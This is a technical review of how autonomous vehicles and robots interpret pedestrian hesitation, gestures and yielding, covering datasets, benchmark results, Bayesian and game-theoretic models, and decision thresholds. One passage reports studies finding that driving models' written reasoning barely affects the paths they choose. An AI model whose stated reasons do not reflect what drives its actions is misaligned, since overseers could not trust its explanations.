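Thresholds for hesitation have to come from recordings of the space where the agent will work. The software should also compare each person's movement with their own movement a few seconds earlier, since someone who always walks slowly isn't hesitating. Changes in speed are the easiest sign to measure. A weight shift of five centimetres, seen from 20 metres away, moves the hips by only two or three pixels in the image, which may be no more than the error in the pose estimate.

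*STC-MGNet*, a crossing-prediction model from October 2026, comes close to handling such a case. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian edges towards the road and then stops near the kerb, and the model correctly predicts that the person won't cross. But this is a single success selected for the paper, and the model made the prediction without identifying the hesitation.

The usual tests are badly suited to hesitation because they give a model only about half a second of video. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 70 centimetres in that time, or roughly one step, so the clip is too short to show them slowing down, pausing and starting again. In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) argue that continuous video captures hesitation better than separate still images. This is plausible, but their clips were also half a second long.

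A model's unstable predictions can also be mistaken for a pedestrian's hesitation. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) tested four models by having them repeatedly predict whether the same pedestrians wanted to cross. One model, PedFormer, was right 72% of the time when they averaged over each pedestrian's samples, but 55% when they counted a pedestrian as wrong if any of the predictions disagreed. When a prediction flips back and forth, the pedestrian may be hesitating, or the model may just be unstable. Logging the pedestrian's measured speed and posture with each prediction would help engineers tell which.

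### Two datasets and what their labels record

Most work on predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road uses two dashboard video datasets, JAAD and PIE. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD, which has 346 short clips from North America and Europe. It improved on earlier datasets by adding labels for behaviour and context to the bounding boxes. PIE, released two years later, has six hours of driving video from central Toronto and includes the car's exact speed, which JAAD lacks.

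*PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) also has labels for pedestrians' intentions. Five people in a laboratory and ten online watched a short clip of each of 1,842 pedestrians and judged whether that person wanted to cross. The viewers agreed closely, and only two pedestrians crossed after being judged not to want to. But nobody asked the pedestrians, so the labels record viewers' guesses, and fifteen viewers can all make the same mistake. For example, bus stops near crossings confused them because people waiting for a bus look much like people waiting to cross.

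JAAD's intention labels are worse because annotators marked everyone who didn't interact with the car as not intending to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba considered these labels too biased to use. Another weakness of PIE is that about 75% of its test samples show people who seemed to want to cross, so a model that always answers "wants to cross" would score about 75%. The best of the four models scored 76%.

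Most researchers predict whether a pedestrian will cross, which anyone can check in the video. But whether someone crosses depends partly on the driver. In the PIE dataset, 898 people seemed to want to cross and didn't, and some of them would presumably have crossed if the car had slowed.

### How well current models predict crossing

The best recent results come from *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026). The model uses half a second of video, the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed to predict whether the person will start crossing one to two seconds later. It was right in 93% of cases on the PIE dataset, level with PedFormer from 2023, and in 89% on the JAAD dataset. Most pedestrians in the data don't cross, so always predicting "won't cross" would be right in about 73% of cases on PIE and 82% on JAAD. On JAAD, the model missed 18% of the people who crossed, and about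 a third of those it predicted would cross didn't.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can read a glance or a wave. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (Achaji, Moreau and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that received only the position and size of the box around each person. It got 91% on PIE without any information about pose, head direction or the street. A model that used a single still image got 71%, no better than always answering "won't cross". The box's movement is therefore nearly enough for this test, and adding body pose and scene layout has improved scores by about two percentage points in five years. That fits the evidence that people mostly communicate through movement, but the test hardly covers the few encounters in which the outcome depends on other cues.

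The car's speed is a questionable input for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. When Landry and Akhloufi removed it, the share of crossing pedestrians that their model correctly identified in the PIE dataset fell from 88% to 76%. The model may partly have learned that people cross in front of cars that are slowing down. That pattern holds when humans drive, but relying on it is circular for an agent that decides whether to slow down partly based on the prediction.

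Models also do worse when they have to work in more than one place. Landry and Akhloufi trained several models on both datasets together, without the car's speed, and tested them on each. Their own model fell to 88% on PIE and stayed at 89% on JAAD, but there it identified only 62% of the people who crossed, down from 82%. An older model by D. Yang and colleagues got 20% on JAAD because it predicted that everybody would cross. Landry and Akhloufi's model also needs about 0.2 seconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in that time. Detecting and tracking people takes additional time.

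### Vision-language models and gestures

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in text. They have learned from a wide range of pictures and writing, so they might supply the context that a small gesture classifier lacks. Published tests have been discouraging, but newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) paired photographs of six hand gestures with written descriptions of eight settings, such as a building site, a hospital ward and a pedestrian crossing. Models had to name the gesture and choose what a safety system should do, from stopping at once to checking because the evidence was too weak. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right action only 53.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common action for each setting, without looking at the photograph, would have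 been right 58.3% of the time.

When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o in words which gesture it was, its score rose only to 56.2%, so better gesture recognition would not have fixed the problem. The four other models, all smaller, almost never chose the option to check, although it was the right answer for a quarter of the items. This is a serious fault in an agent that works among people, because it would commit to one interpretation of nearly every unclear gesture.

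The test used still images, and a small group agreed on the right answers without measuring how often other people would give them. It also contains only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, so GPT-4o's true score could plausibly lie between 40% and 66%. A team choosing a model today should rerun the test on current models, with video from its own site.

Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested models on only eight video clips of one actor in front of a white wall. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed gestures and false reports. Three models small enough to run inside a vehicle scored between 0.14 and 0.39, while licensed drivers scored 0.70. The drivers were also often wrong, probably because the clips didn't show the surroundings.

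Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross is easier than understanding a gesture. Zambare and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on short JAAD clips without training it for the task, and its predictions were 73% accurate. It beat the specialised models they compared it with, but their figures imply that about four in five of the test pedestrians crossed, so always answering "crossing" would have been more accurate.

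| Source | Task | Test set | Score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Akhloufi | Will this person start to cross in 1–2 seconds? | PIE | 93% | 73%, always "won't cross" |
| Landry and Akhloufi | The same | JAAD, all pedestrians | 89% | 82%, always "won't cross" |
| Achaji and colleagues | The same, from boxes alone | PIE | 91% | 73%, always "won't cross" |
| Zambare and colleagues | Will this person be crossing in 1 second? | JAAD, pedestrians with behaviour labels | 73% | About 80%, always "crossing" |
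| Mahdi and colleagues | Which of four gestures is this? | Part of a set of 180 clips | 87% | 29%, always "Stop" |
| Kim and colleagues | What should a safety system do? | 4,800 pairs of photograph and setting | 53% | 58%, the usual action for each setting |

### Where detection fails

PIE contains only daytime footage in sunny or overcast weather, so a score of 93% doesn't show how well a system would work on a wet night. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but it captures much less detail of a face or hand than a camera does in daylight. At night, an agent may still be able to estimate walking speed well when it can't detect a glance at all.

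Parked cars, luggage and other people can hide parts of the body, including the feet and hips that would show a hesitation. Pose software often guesses the position of a hidden joint, so it should also give the later steps an estimate of how reliable each point is. If it can't find a hand, it should report "hand not visible" rather than "no gesture", because the hidden hand may be making one. Losing sight of someone whose signals the agent must obey, such as a police officer, calls for stricter handling.

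A detector can also describe a gesture correctly but miss that it's meant for someone else. Mahdi and colleagues selected only videos that faced the pedestrian, so their classifier had little chance to learn what a wave to a friend looks like from the side. Software can check whether the person's head and chest point at the agent, and whether somebody else stands in line with the gesture. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports pilot tests in which vision alone wasn't reliable enough, and suggests that a whistle could help an agent recognize that a traffic director's gesture is meant for it. Models can also report gestures that never happened. Bossen and colleagues showed ChatGPT a picture of a girl walking with her arms at her sides, and it answered that she was raising one arm to wave or point.

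The failures that worry me least on paper may matter most on the street, because they concern people who seldom appear in the data.

An average score can easily hide a model's failures on small groups of pedestrians. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the test cases and a model got every one of them wrong, its score would drop by at most one percentage point. Landry and Akhloufi give no separate scores for children, wheelchair users or people with white canes. The PIE dataset labels pedestrians by age, so researchers could at least check the results for children.

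The measurements also assume a typical walking adult. A child has shorter arms and a bigger head relative to the torso, so a hand raised to head height produces a different measurement than it would for an adult. A wheelchair user takes no steps, so a rule triggered by a foot leaving the kerb will never fire, and leaning forward may only mean pushing the wheels.

Someone with a white cane may listen for the car without turning towards it, and software that relies on head movement could conclude that this person doesn't mean to cross. A classifier not trained on cane users could make a more dangerous error and report that a blind pedestrian is waving the car on. Mahdi and colleagues list an arm swinging from side to side at hip or chest height as a sign for giving way, and a person sweeping a cane moves one hand from side to side at about hip height. Teams can look for such errors before deployment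 by filming consenting cane and wheelchair users and reporting the results for these users separately. Simulated pedestrians could enlarge the sample, but only if somebody has first recorded how real cane and wheelchair users move.

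## Working out what an ambiguous signal means

Suppose the detection software reports that a person at the kerb, facing the agent, has swept one arm across the body. The agent still has to work out what the person meant. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which combines how common each meaning is with how well it explains the cue:

P(meaning | cue) = P(cue | meaning) × P(meaning) ÷ P(cue)

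P(meaning) is the prior, or how probable the meaning was before the cue appeared. P(cue | meaning) is the likelihood, or the share of people who mean that who would produce the cue. P(cue) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the meanings. Dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities sum to one.

In the example below, the wave has three possible meanings, and the person then steps back from the kerb. All the numbers are invented.

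| Meaning | Prior | Likelihood of the wave | After the wave | Likelihood of stepping back | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go ahead" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| "Wait, I am crossing" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Not meant for the agent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

The prior favours "wait, I am crossing" because most people at this kerb want to cross. But only 10% of them would signal this with a sweeping wave, compared with 60% of people who want the agent to go. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.05 and 0.06. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.29, gives the probabilities after the wave. These become the priors for the next cue, the step back, which shifts them further in the same direction.

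The 2% is small but important because it covers the case where the person walks out in front of the agent. There are good reasons to think it is too low.

### Cues that come together

Multiplying likelihoods like this is correct only if waving and stepping back are independent among people who mean the same thing. They probably aren't, because a big sweep of the arm can shift the body backwards whatever the person means. For each meaning, the likelihood of stepping back should therefore be the share who step back among people who waved with that meaning. If those shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the final probabilities would be 0.73, 0.10 and 0.16. "Go ahead" is still the best guess, but the chance that the person is about to cross is now 10%.

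Video makes this mistake easy to repeat. A camera running at 30 frames per second records the same wave in many frames. If software counted ten of those frames as separate cues, then after a third of a second it would put the chance that the wave means "wait, I am crossing" at about one in 36 million. Counting each gesture once avoids most of this error.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, handle correlated cues by adding a hidden factor. They note that a car's appearance and movement are linked in subtle ways. For example, sports cars may be more likely to drive aggressively, and trucks less likely to turn suddenly. Their network learns a set of hidden numbers that account for both the camera image and the movement, and treats the two as independent only given those numbers. Training it requires many recorded encounters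 in which both cues appear, which will be hard to find for rare gestures.

### Priors from the wrong place

If drivers at another site rarely stop for anyone, people there may seldom wave a vehicle on. With priors of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the same wave gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.32, so the agent still can't tell which meaning is right.

Traffic law is a poor source of priors about who will go first. Mohammadi (2025), in *Computational models for safe interactions between automated vehicles and cyclists*, studied a junction in Gothenburg where cyclists on a marked path have priority over vehicles crossing it. But the vehicle went first in 35% of encounters, so an agent that relied on the law to predict what drivers would do would often be wrong there.

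Leaving the prior out is also risky. Jain and colleagues simulated a robot car meeting another car that would either go straight on or turn left across its path. Until the other car began to turn, its movement fitted both goals about equally well. One method, maximum likelihood, ignored the prior and chose whichever goal best explained the movement so far. In 17% of the trials where the left-turning car arrived first, the robot using this method came closer to the other car than in any run where the robot was given the other car's goal. Jain and colleagues counted these trials as collisions.

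A robot that used the prior alone and ignored the movement did about as badly, at 18%. When the robot used both, the rate was 0.8% if it planned around the single most probable goal and zero if it planned around the whole range of probabilities. So most of the improvement came from better inference, and planning for several possibilities added a little more. However, the simulation favoured the method, because the other car followed the same model of behaviour that the robot assumed, and the prior came from the same mix of drivers as the test.

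### Meanings missing from the list

The probabilities add up to one even when none of the listed meanings is right. Someone may sweep an arm to warn the agent about a child behind a parked van, or sweep a white cane while setting off across the road. The agent can't detect this from the probabilities alone, because the likelihoods affect them only through their ratios. If the movement were a hundred times rarer under every meaning (0.006, 0.001 and 0.003), the probabilities would still be 0.62, 0.17 and 0.21, but P(cue) would fall from 0.29 to 0.0029. An agent should therefore check P(cue) before dividing by it, and treat a very low value as a warning that the list may be incomplete.

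Flagging unfamiliar cases hasn't yet helped much in published tests. The network in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) measures how far each case is from its training data. Leaving out the least familiar fifth of cases raised its accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Perhaps the test set contained few strange cases, but a team can't assume such a check will catch the white cane.

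The list in the example also mixes up what the gesture means with what the person will do next. A man waving to a friend across the street fits "not meant for the agent," but he may well be about to walk over to the friend. It would be safer to keep separate probabilities for what the gesture means and for whether the person is about to cross.

### The person is reacting too

The person at the kerb is also watching the agent. If it brakes because she will probably cross, she becomes more likely to cross, whereas she would probably have waited if it had kept its speed. Whether she will cross therefore isn't settled until the agent chooses what to do. Jain and colleagues point out that predicting what the person will do and then planning around that prediction doesn't work here, because changing the plan can change the prediction.

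Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, use a simple measure that shows this. Suppose the car will reach the point where the two paths meet in T seconds, and the pedestrian is d metres from that point, walking at speed v. The constant acceleration she would need to arrive at the same moment is

a = 2(d − vT) ÷ T²

If a is positive, she would have to speed up to get there at the same time as the car, so she will tend to let it pass. If a is negative, she is on course to arrive before the car and will tend to go first. Suppose she is 4.5 metres away, walking at 1.2 metres per second, and the car is three seconds away. Then a is +0.2 metres per second squared. If the car brakes so that it will take five seconds, a becomes −0.12 and the prediction reverses, even though her walk hasn't changed.

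Sun and colleagues fitted this measure twice, once from each side's point of view, to 275 encounters that drones had filmed at junctions without traffic lights. It predicted who went first about 95% of the time. Combining the two views gives four states, depending on whether each side tends to go or yield. If both tend to yield, they may end up waiting for each other. An agent that predicted only the pedestrian's behaviour would see that she was about to wait, but not recognise that she was waiting for the agent.

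The agent's movement is also a signal, even if its designers didn't intend it as one. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models this with two drivers. The second driver sees the first driver's path and uses Bayes' rule, with a simple model of how the first one drives, to update their beliefs about the first driver's preferences. To predict how people will respond to its movements, an agent therefore needs some idea of how they think it drives. That may be hard where people have never encountered a driverless vehicle, since they may interpret its movements based on how humans drive or something they saw in the news.

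### Yielding as a game

Game-theoretic models deal with this by treating the two choices together, so each side's best move depends on the other's. In the payoff table for the woman and the driver, the two outcomes in which one goes and the other waits are Nash equilibria, meaning neither person could do better by changing only their own choice.

Conventional game models assume that people choose perfectly. Behavioural ones allow for mistakes, often with a rule called quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

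P(action) = exp(λ × payoff of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × payoff) over all the person's actions

The number λ measures how reliably someone picks the best option. When λ is zero, they choose at random, and as it increases, they get closer to always choosing the best option.

For the woman in the table, with λ set to 1, if she is 95% sure that the driver will wait, going is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 on average and waiting is worth 0.05, so the rule gives her a 4% chance of going. If slight braking makes her 99% sure, going is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.01, and her chance of going rises to 73%. A small change in what she believes about the car can therefore matter more for predicting whether she will go than anything the car's cameras detect about her.

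The driver's choice follows the same rule, so a solution to the model is a pair of probabilities that are consistent with each other. In one such pair, the woman goes 88% of the time and the driver almost always waits. Both stand still in the remaining 12%, which sometimes happens on real streets but never in the orderly Nash outcomes.

*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* tested the two kinds of model on 32 pairs of people, each with a driver and a pedestrian in linked simulators. It compared four models, which combined two ways of setting the payoffs with two ways of solving the game. The behavioural model predicted the outcomes best. The pairs differed a lot from one another, so using one value of λ for everybody is probably too crude.

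Researchers ran all these tests in real or simulated traffic, and the payoffs indoors would be different. If bumping into a slow cleaning robot counted as a loss of 3 instead of 100, two parties with no signals and no custom would each go a third of the time instead of 2%, and would collide about once in nine tries. An agent that used road payoffs in a shop would expect people to be far more cautious than they are.

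### Drivers and cyclists in Gothenburg

The best test of these ideas on a real street comes from Mohammadi, Kalantari, Markkula and colleagues (2025), in *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*. They took 156 encounters between one cyclist and one vehicle from 14 days of recordings at the Gothenburg junction, and compared behavioural game models with logit models. A logit model adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability, in this case the probability that the cyclist would cross first.

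In the logit models, movement mattered most, especially the speeds and the difference in arrival times, but adding glances and pedalling improved the models. Cyclists who kept pedalling or turned their heads towards the vehicle were more likely to go first. In an earlier analysis of 105 encounters there, Mohammadi combined both kinds of cue and predicted the outcome correctly 83% of the time. Always predicting that the cyclist would go first would have been right in about 65% of the original encounters.

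At this junction, cyclists who turned their heads to look at a car were more likely to go first. A designer guessing the likelihoods could reasonably have assumed that a cyclist who looks at a car is thinking of stopping for it, which is why guessing them is risky.

The game models predicted the outcome better than the logit models, although their only cue was the difference in arrival times. The study therefore supports the separate conclusions that body cues add information beyond movement and that modelling both sides' choices works better than adding up factors. It doesn't show how much glances and pedalling would add to a game model, which an agent's designers would most like to know. All the data also come from one junction.

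Truck and taxi drivers were also less likely to yield than car drivers when the difference in arrival times was the same, and they approached faster. Mohammadi and colleagues combined truck and taxi drivers because there were few of either, so the result may not hold for each group. Still, an agent could use a different prior for taxis, which it can recognise from a long way off.

A later driving-simulator study by Mohammadi, Bruneau and Dozza, *Modeling vehicle-cyclists' interactions to support automated driving and advanced driving assistance systems*, found that the driver's gaze also helped to predict yielding. Drivers who looked at the cyclist sooner yielded more often. The study measured gaze with eye-tracking glasses, though, and an agent will rarely get gaze data as useful by looking at another car's windscreen.

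### Three ways to build it

A team can write down the probabilities or payoffs, train a network on recorded encounters, or give the scene to a large multimodal model that reasons about it in words.

| Approach | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit probabilistic model, including game models | A list of meanings, with priors and likelihoods (or payoffs) that fit the site | Meanings missing from the list, correlated cues, and scenes too varied to describe by hand |
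| Network trained on recorded encounters | Large numbers of labelled encounters from similar places | New places, rare people and gestures, and agents that behave unlike the recorded drivers |
| Large multimodal model | Little or no local training, but a lot of computing and time to answer | Mistakes that are hard to foresee, slow answers, and stated reasons that may not affect the action |

Explicit models can work with little data, as the 156 Gothenburg encounters show, and engineers can see which number caused a mistake. But these models depend on their designers' assumptions. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a typical example, uses a fixed list of intentions and several ways of carrying out each one. A driver who yields, for instance, may brake gently or suddenly. The designers set the numbers beforehand, from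 recordings or expert judgement, and the vehicle can't change them on the road. If people at a new site yield by swerving, the model will probably misclassify the swerve.

Trained networks can learn combinations of cues that their designers didn't think to specify. The small network in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* works from a structured description of the scene, yet it beat recent vision-language models on one set of driving videos, with an F1 score of 0.90. It scored 0.78 on a more varied set.

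A network also predicts only what its labels record. Most labels record whether someone crossed, so the network outputs a probability of crossing, which doesn't reveal whether a wave meant "go ahead" or "thank you". A car can still use a network during an exchange. The responsive car that Yang and colleagues tested kept running its network on the other driver's latest movements as it slowed down, and it set off once the network's output favoured going.

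Large multimodal models are attractive because their training already covers bus stops, dogs on leads and people hailing taxis. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) tested whether two of them could predict if a pedestrian would cross, using 115 night-time clips from six cities. Each clip lasted two seconds and ended just as the pedestrian either stepped out or stayed put. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 60% of the clips and ChatGPT 5.5 on 79%, while five people with driving licences averaged 88%. Only 32 of the pedestrians crossed, so always answering "no" would have scored 72%. Gemini predicted 48 crossings, of which 17 happened. A vehicle that relied on it would have repeatedly stopped for people who weren't crossing and failed to anticipate nearly half of those who were.

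ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 65% in Buenos Aires to 100% in Tokyo. With only 20 clips from each of those two cities, some of that difference is chance. People also did worst in Buenos Aires. Newer models have replaced both of the models tested and may well do better. A team would still have to test them at its own site, because it could not have predicted the Buenos Aires result from the Tokyo one.

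When a driving model gives its reasons in words, those reasons may have little to do with the path it takes. That would weaken an apparent advantage of answers in words over the other approaches, which is that they give engineers an explanation to check. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how driving models went from captioning scenes to writing out their reasoning before choosing a path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the reasoning of two such models with contradictory instructions, such as to brake hard, turn or accelerate, while leaving the scene the same. As long as a model had the camera images or its own recent movement, it drove almost the same path every time.

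There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning does affect its driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of a driving model called Alpamayo-R1. Its path changed 5.3 times as much when its written reasoning changed as when it didn't. However, a disturbance big enough to alter the reasoning might have altered the path anyway. *CausalDriveBench* is a better test of whether the words matter because it changed them directly. One of the two models it tested was a later Alpamayo. For now, an agent's statement that it stopped because a woman waved is weak evidence that the wave was the reason.

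Another problem is that long verbal reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems. If a model took two seconds to write out its reasons, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 28 metres in that time.

Teams can combine these approaches. Jain and colleagues put a game solver inside a trained network, so what the network learns from recordings has to take the form of the other driver's goals. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) starts from a quantal response game and uses a small network to help fit the game's settings to real drivers. Large multimodal models would probably be most useful offline, where they could go through recordings from a site and suggest meanings the designers had left off the list, such as the warning about the child behind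 the van. Somebody would still have to watch the footage and count how often people there wave for that reason.

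## Acting while the meaning is still unclear

In the United States, a family of four wanted to cross a residential street where there was no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. The car stopped right beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving too, and they jumped back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted an apology, explaining that the car was self-driving.

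The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes this case, which comes from a study by Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts testing the cars. Companies keep their cars' actual performance secret, so outsiders have to rely on publicly available material. People may be more likely to post strange moments than dull ones, and the videos can't show how often cars behave this way. But Barry Brown says the family's case resembles the main problem the team found.

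Better gesture recognition would have helped only if it had worked quickly. If the car had taken ten seconds to work out that the wave meant "go ahead", it would have been right about the wave but would still have set off at the same moment as the family, because the wave was out of date by then. An agent often has to choose an action, even if that action is standing still, before it knows what someone means.

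### How a stop becomes a stand-off

The family had run into the halting problem, a stop that other people can't interpret. Nobody outside the company can see what the car's software calculated, but such a stop probably turns into a stand-off like this:

1. The car can't predict what the people at the kerb will do, so it stops.
2. The people know that drivers often stop to let someone cross. They think about going, but they see no driver who could confirm the offer, so they wait.
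3. The longer the car stands still, the more it seems to be yielding. Meanwhile, the longer the people stand still, the more confident the software becomes that they won't cross.
4. Both sides reach their conclusions at about the same time, and both go.
5. Each sees the other move and stops. They are back where they started, but now each has a reason to distrust the other's stops.

Waiting longer doesn't fix this, because the misleading evidence builds up on both sides at once.

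Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* reports that, in the team's recordings, the cars most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. Some of these situations were minor, such as a driver who was slow to enter a junction or a traffic cone slightly out of place. Human drivers would clear up the confusion with a gesture, the horn or a glance.

Stockholm University describes similar trouble at American four-way stops, where Brown has filmed self-driving cars. The cars stop and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. When they do go, they sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, and then stop again. The delay probably causes many of these simultaneous starts. A driver who goes promptly is moving before anyone else gives up waiting. If an agent hesitates for several seconds, other drivers start looking for their own chance to go. If one of them sets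 off within about half a second of the agent, neither has time to react before moving.

Hannah Pelikan, who rode self-driving shuttle buses to film them, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". She would prefer a bus to notice when people are making space for it and accelerate quickly. That is good advice if the bus is right that they are making space, so designers have to decide how sure it must be before it accelerates.

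### Robots that freeze in crowds

Indoor robots had a similar problem years earlier. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a scene gets complicated enough, the planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although there is usually a way through.

One cause of freezing is that the software allows for so many possible paths for each person that together they cover the whole floor. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze if its software didn't model how people and robots cooperate. In a packed corridor, the paths people would take if the robot weren't there may leave no gap. People make a gap when they see the robot coming, but software that doesn't account for this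 won't find a way through.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their robot, which wore a sun hat to make it easier to notice, had to travel six metres through the crowd. It made 488 runs, some steered by a person and the others using one of four planning methods. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, and such runs counted as unsafe.

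The simplest planner drove straight ahead and slowed down whenever a collision seemed possible. It was always safe, but when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward. Another planner could steer around people, but it predicted their paths without accounting for how they would respond to the robot. It was unsafe in 63% of its runs, often because it tried to creep along the walls and couldn't steer precisely enough. The best planner assumed that people and the robot would make room for each other, and only 19% of its runs were unsafe.

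That comparison makes the best planner look safer than it was, because more of its runs were in sparse crowds. Its results suggest that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe in the mix of crowds the wall-hugging planner faced, which is still only half that planner's rate. The operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

When its path was blocked, the robot running the best planner turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, so people could see that it was trying to get somewhere. With the simplest planner, the robot just stopped. Trautman and colleagues note that people can't easily tell whether a stopped robot is switched off or waiting for them, a difficulty that was named the halting problem a decade later. Turning on the spot isn't always clear either. The airport robot that wiggled in front of the café queue mostly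 made people stare.

### How sure is sure enough?

An agent that waits until it is certain will often wait too long, so it needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. Let p be the chance that a person will step into its path. L is the cost of the conflict if she steps out while the agent is moving, and D is the cost of waiting for someone who was never going to cross. Moving then costs p × L on average. Waiting costs (1 − p) × D, because the wait is needless only if she stays where she is. The agent should move only if

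p × L < (1 − p) × D

which is the same as p < D ÷ (D + L).

Suppose the loss is 5 for a needless wait and 500 for a conflict at normal driving speed. The agent may drive on only if p is below 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. If it creeps forward instead, a conflict is much less serious, so suppose L falls to 50. The threshold then rises to 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%.

In the sweeping wave example, p is 2% if the wave and the step back are independent cues, and 10% if they aren't.

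| Action | L | Threshold for p | If p is 2% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 500 | 1% | No: moving costs 10, waiting 4.9 | No: moving costs 50, waiting 4.5 |
| Creep | 50 | 9% | Yes: moving costs 1, waiting 4.9 | No: moving costs 5, waiting 4.5 |

At 2% the agent may creep but not drive on, and at 10% it should stay where it is. The values of L and D are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold. The table slightly overstates the benefit of creeping, because a creeping agent still loses time. If creeping saved only half the time lost in a needless wait, its threshold would be about 5%, so the agent could still creep at 2%.

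Creeping is less dangerous mainly because a slow machine can stop almost at once. Its stopping distance is

v × t + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is how hard it brakes. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, an agent stops in 0.55 metres. At 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h, with the same delay and braking twice as hard, it needs 10.4 metres. If someone stepped out five metres ahead of it, it would still be travelling at about 24 km/h when it reached them.

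Because people react to the agent, p in this rule should be the chance that the person would step out if the agent took the action it is considering. The family might well have stayed on the kerb if the car had kept rolling when they waved, but they were much more likely to step out after it had stood still for ten seconds. L also varies from person to person. A bump that would not seriously hurt an adult could badly hurt a small child, so the agent should need a lower p before it moves near a child.

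D can be very large too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of incidents in which driverless vehicles caused trouble by stopping. In Austin, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew heading there. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and couldn't clear the road. A delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine. Reports like these can't show how common the problem is, but they show that a needless wait sometimes does far more harm than a few seconds' delay.

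If D rose to 500 because an ambulance was stuck behind the agent, the rule would let the agent drive at someone who was 49% likely to step out, which no one would accept. A team should therefore set a limit on p above which the agent never drives on, however high D is. A high D should instead make the agent try harder to get out of the way, for example by reversing or pulling in to the side.

### Creeping to find out

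An agent can also creep forward to find out what a person intends. If it moves half a metre, someone who meant to let it go first will probably stay back, while someone who meant to cross may step forward, raise a hand or glare at it.

Creeping forward can show an agent whether to drive on or stop. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a person means to cross, which is low enough for the agent to creep but too high for it to drive on. Suppose also that when the agent creeps, 90% of people who mean to let it go stay still, but only 10% of people who mean to cross stay still. If the person stays still, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that they mean to cross to about 0.2%, and the agent can drive on. If they move forward, the chance rises to about 16%, and the agent should stop.

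Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built this idea into a car's planning software. The software keeps a probability b for each state a driver might be in, here attentive or distracted, and measures its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ b × log b

Measured in bits, entropy is 1 when the two states are equally likely and falls to about 0.47 when one is 90% likely. The software looks for actions that it expects to reduce entropy, and weighs the expected reduction against its other goals, including avoiding a collision. To predict how drivers will react, it uses a model in which distracted drivers give less weight to avoiding other cars.

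Eight people drove in a simple simulator alongside a car controlled by the software, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. At a junction, the software inched its car forward without being explicitly programmed to. Attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the car go. When drivers were distracted, the car stopped and even backed up to make room for them. The software estimated whether drivers were paying attention more accurately when it probed them by moving than when it only observed them.

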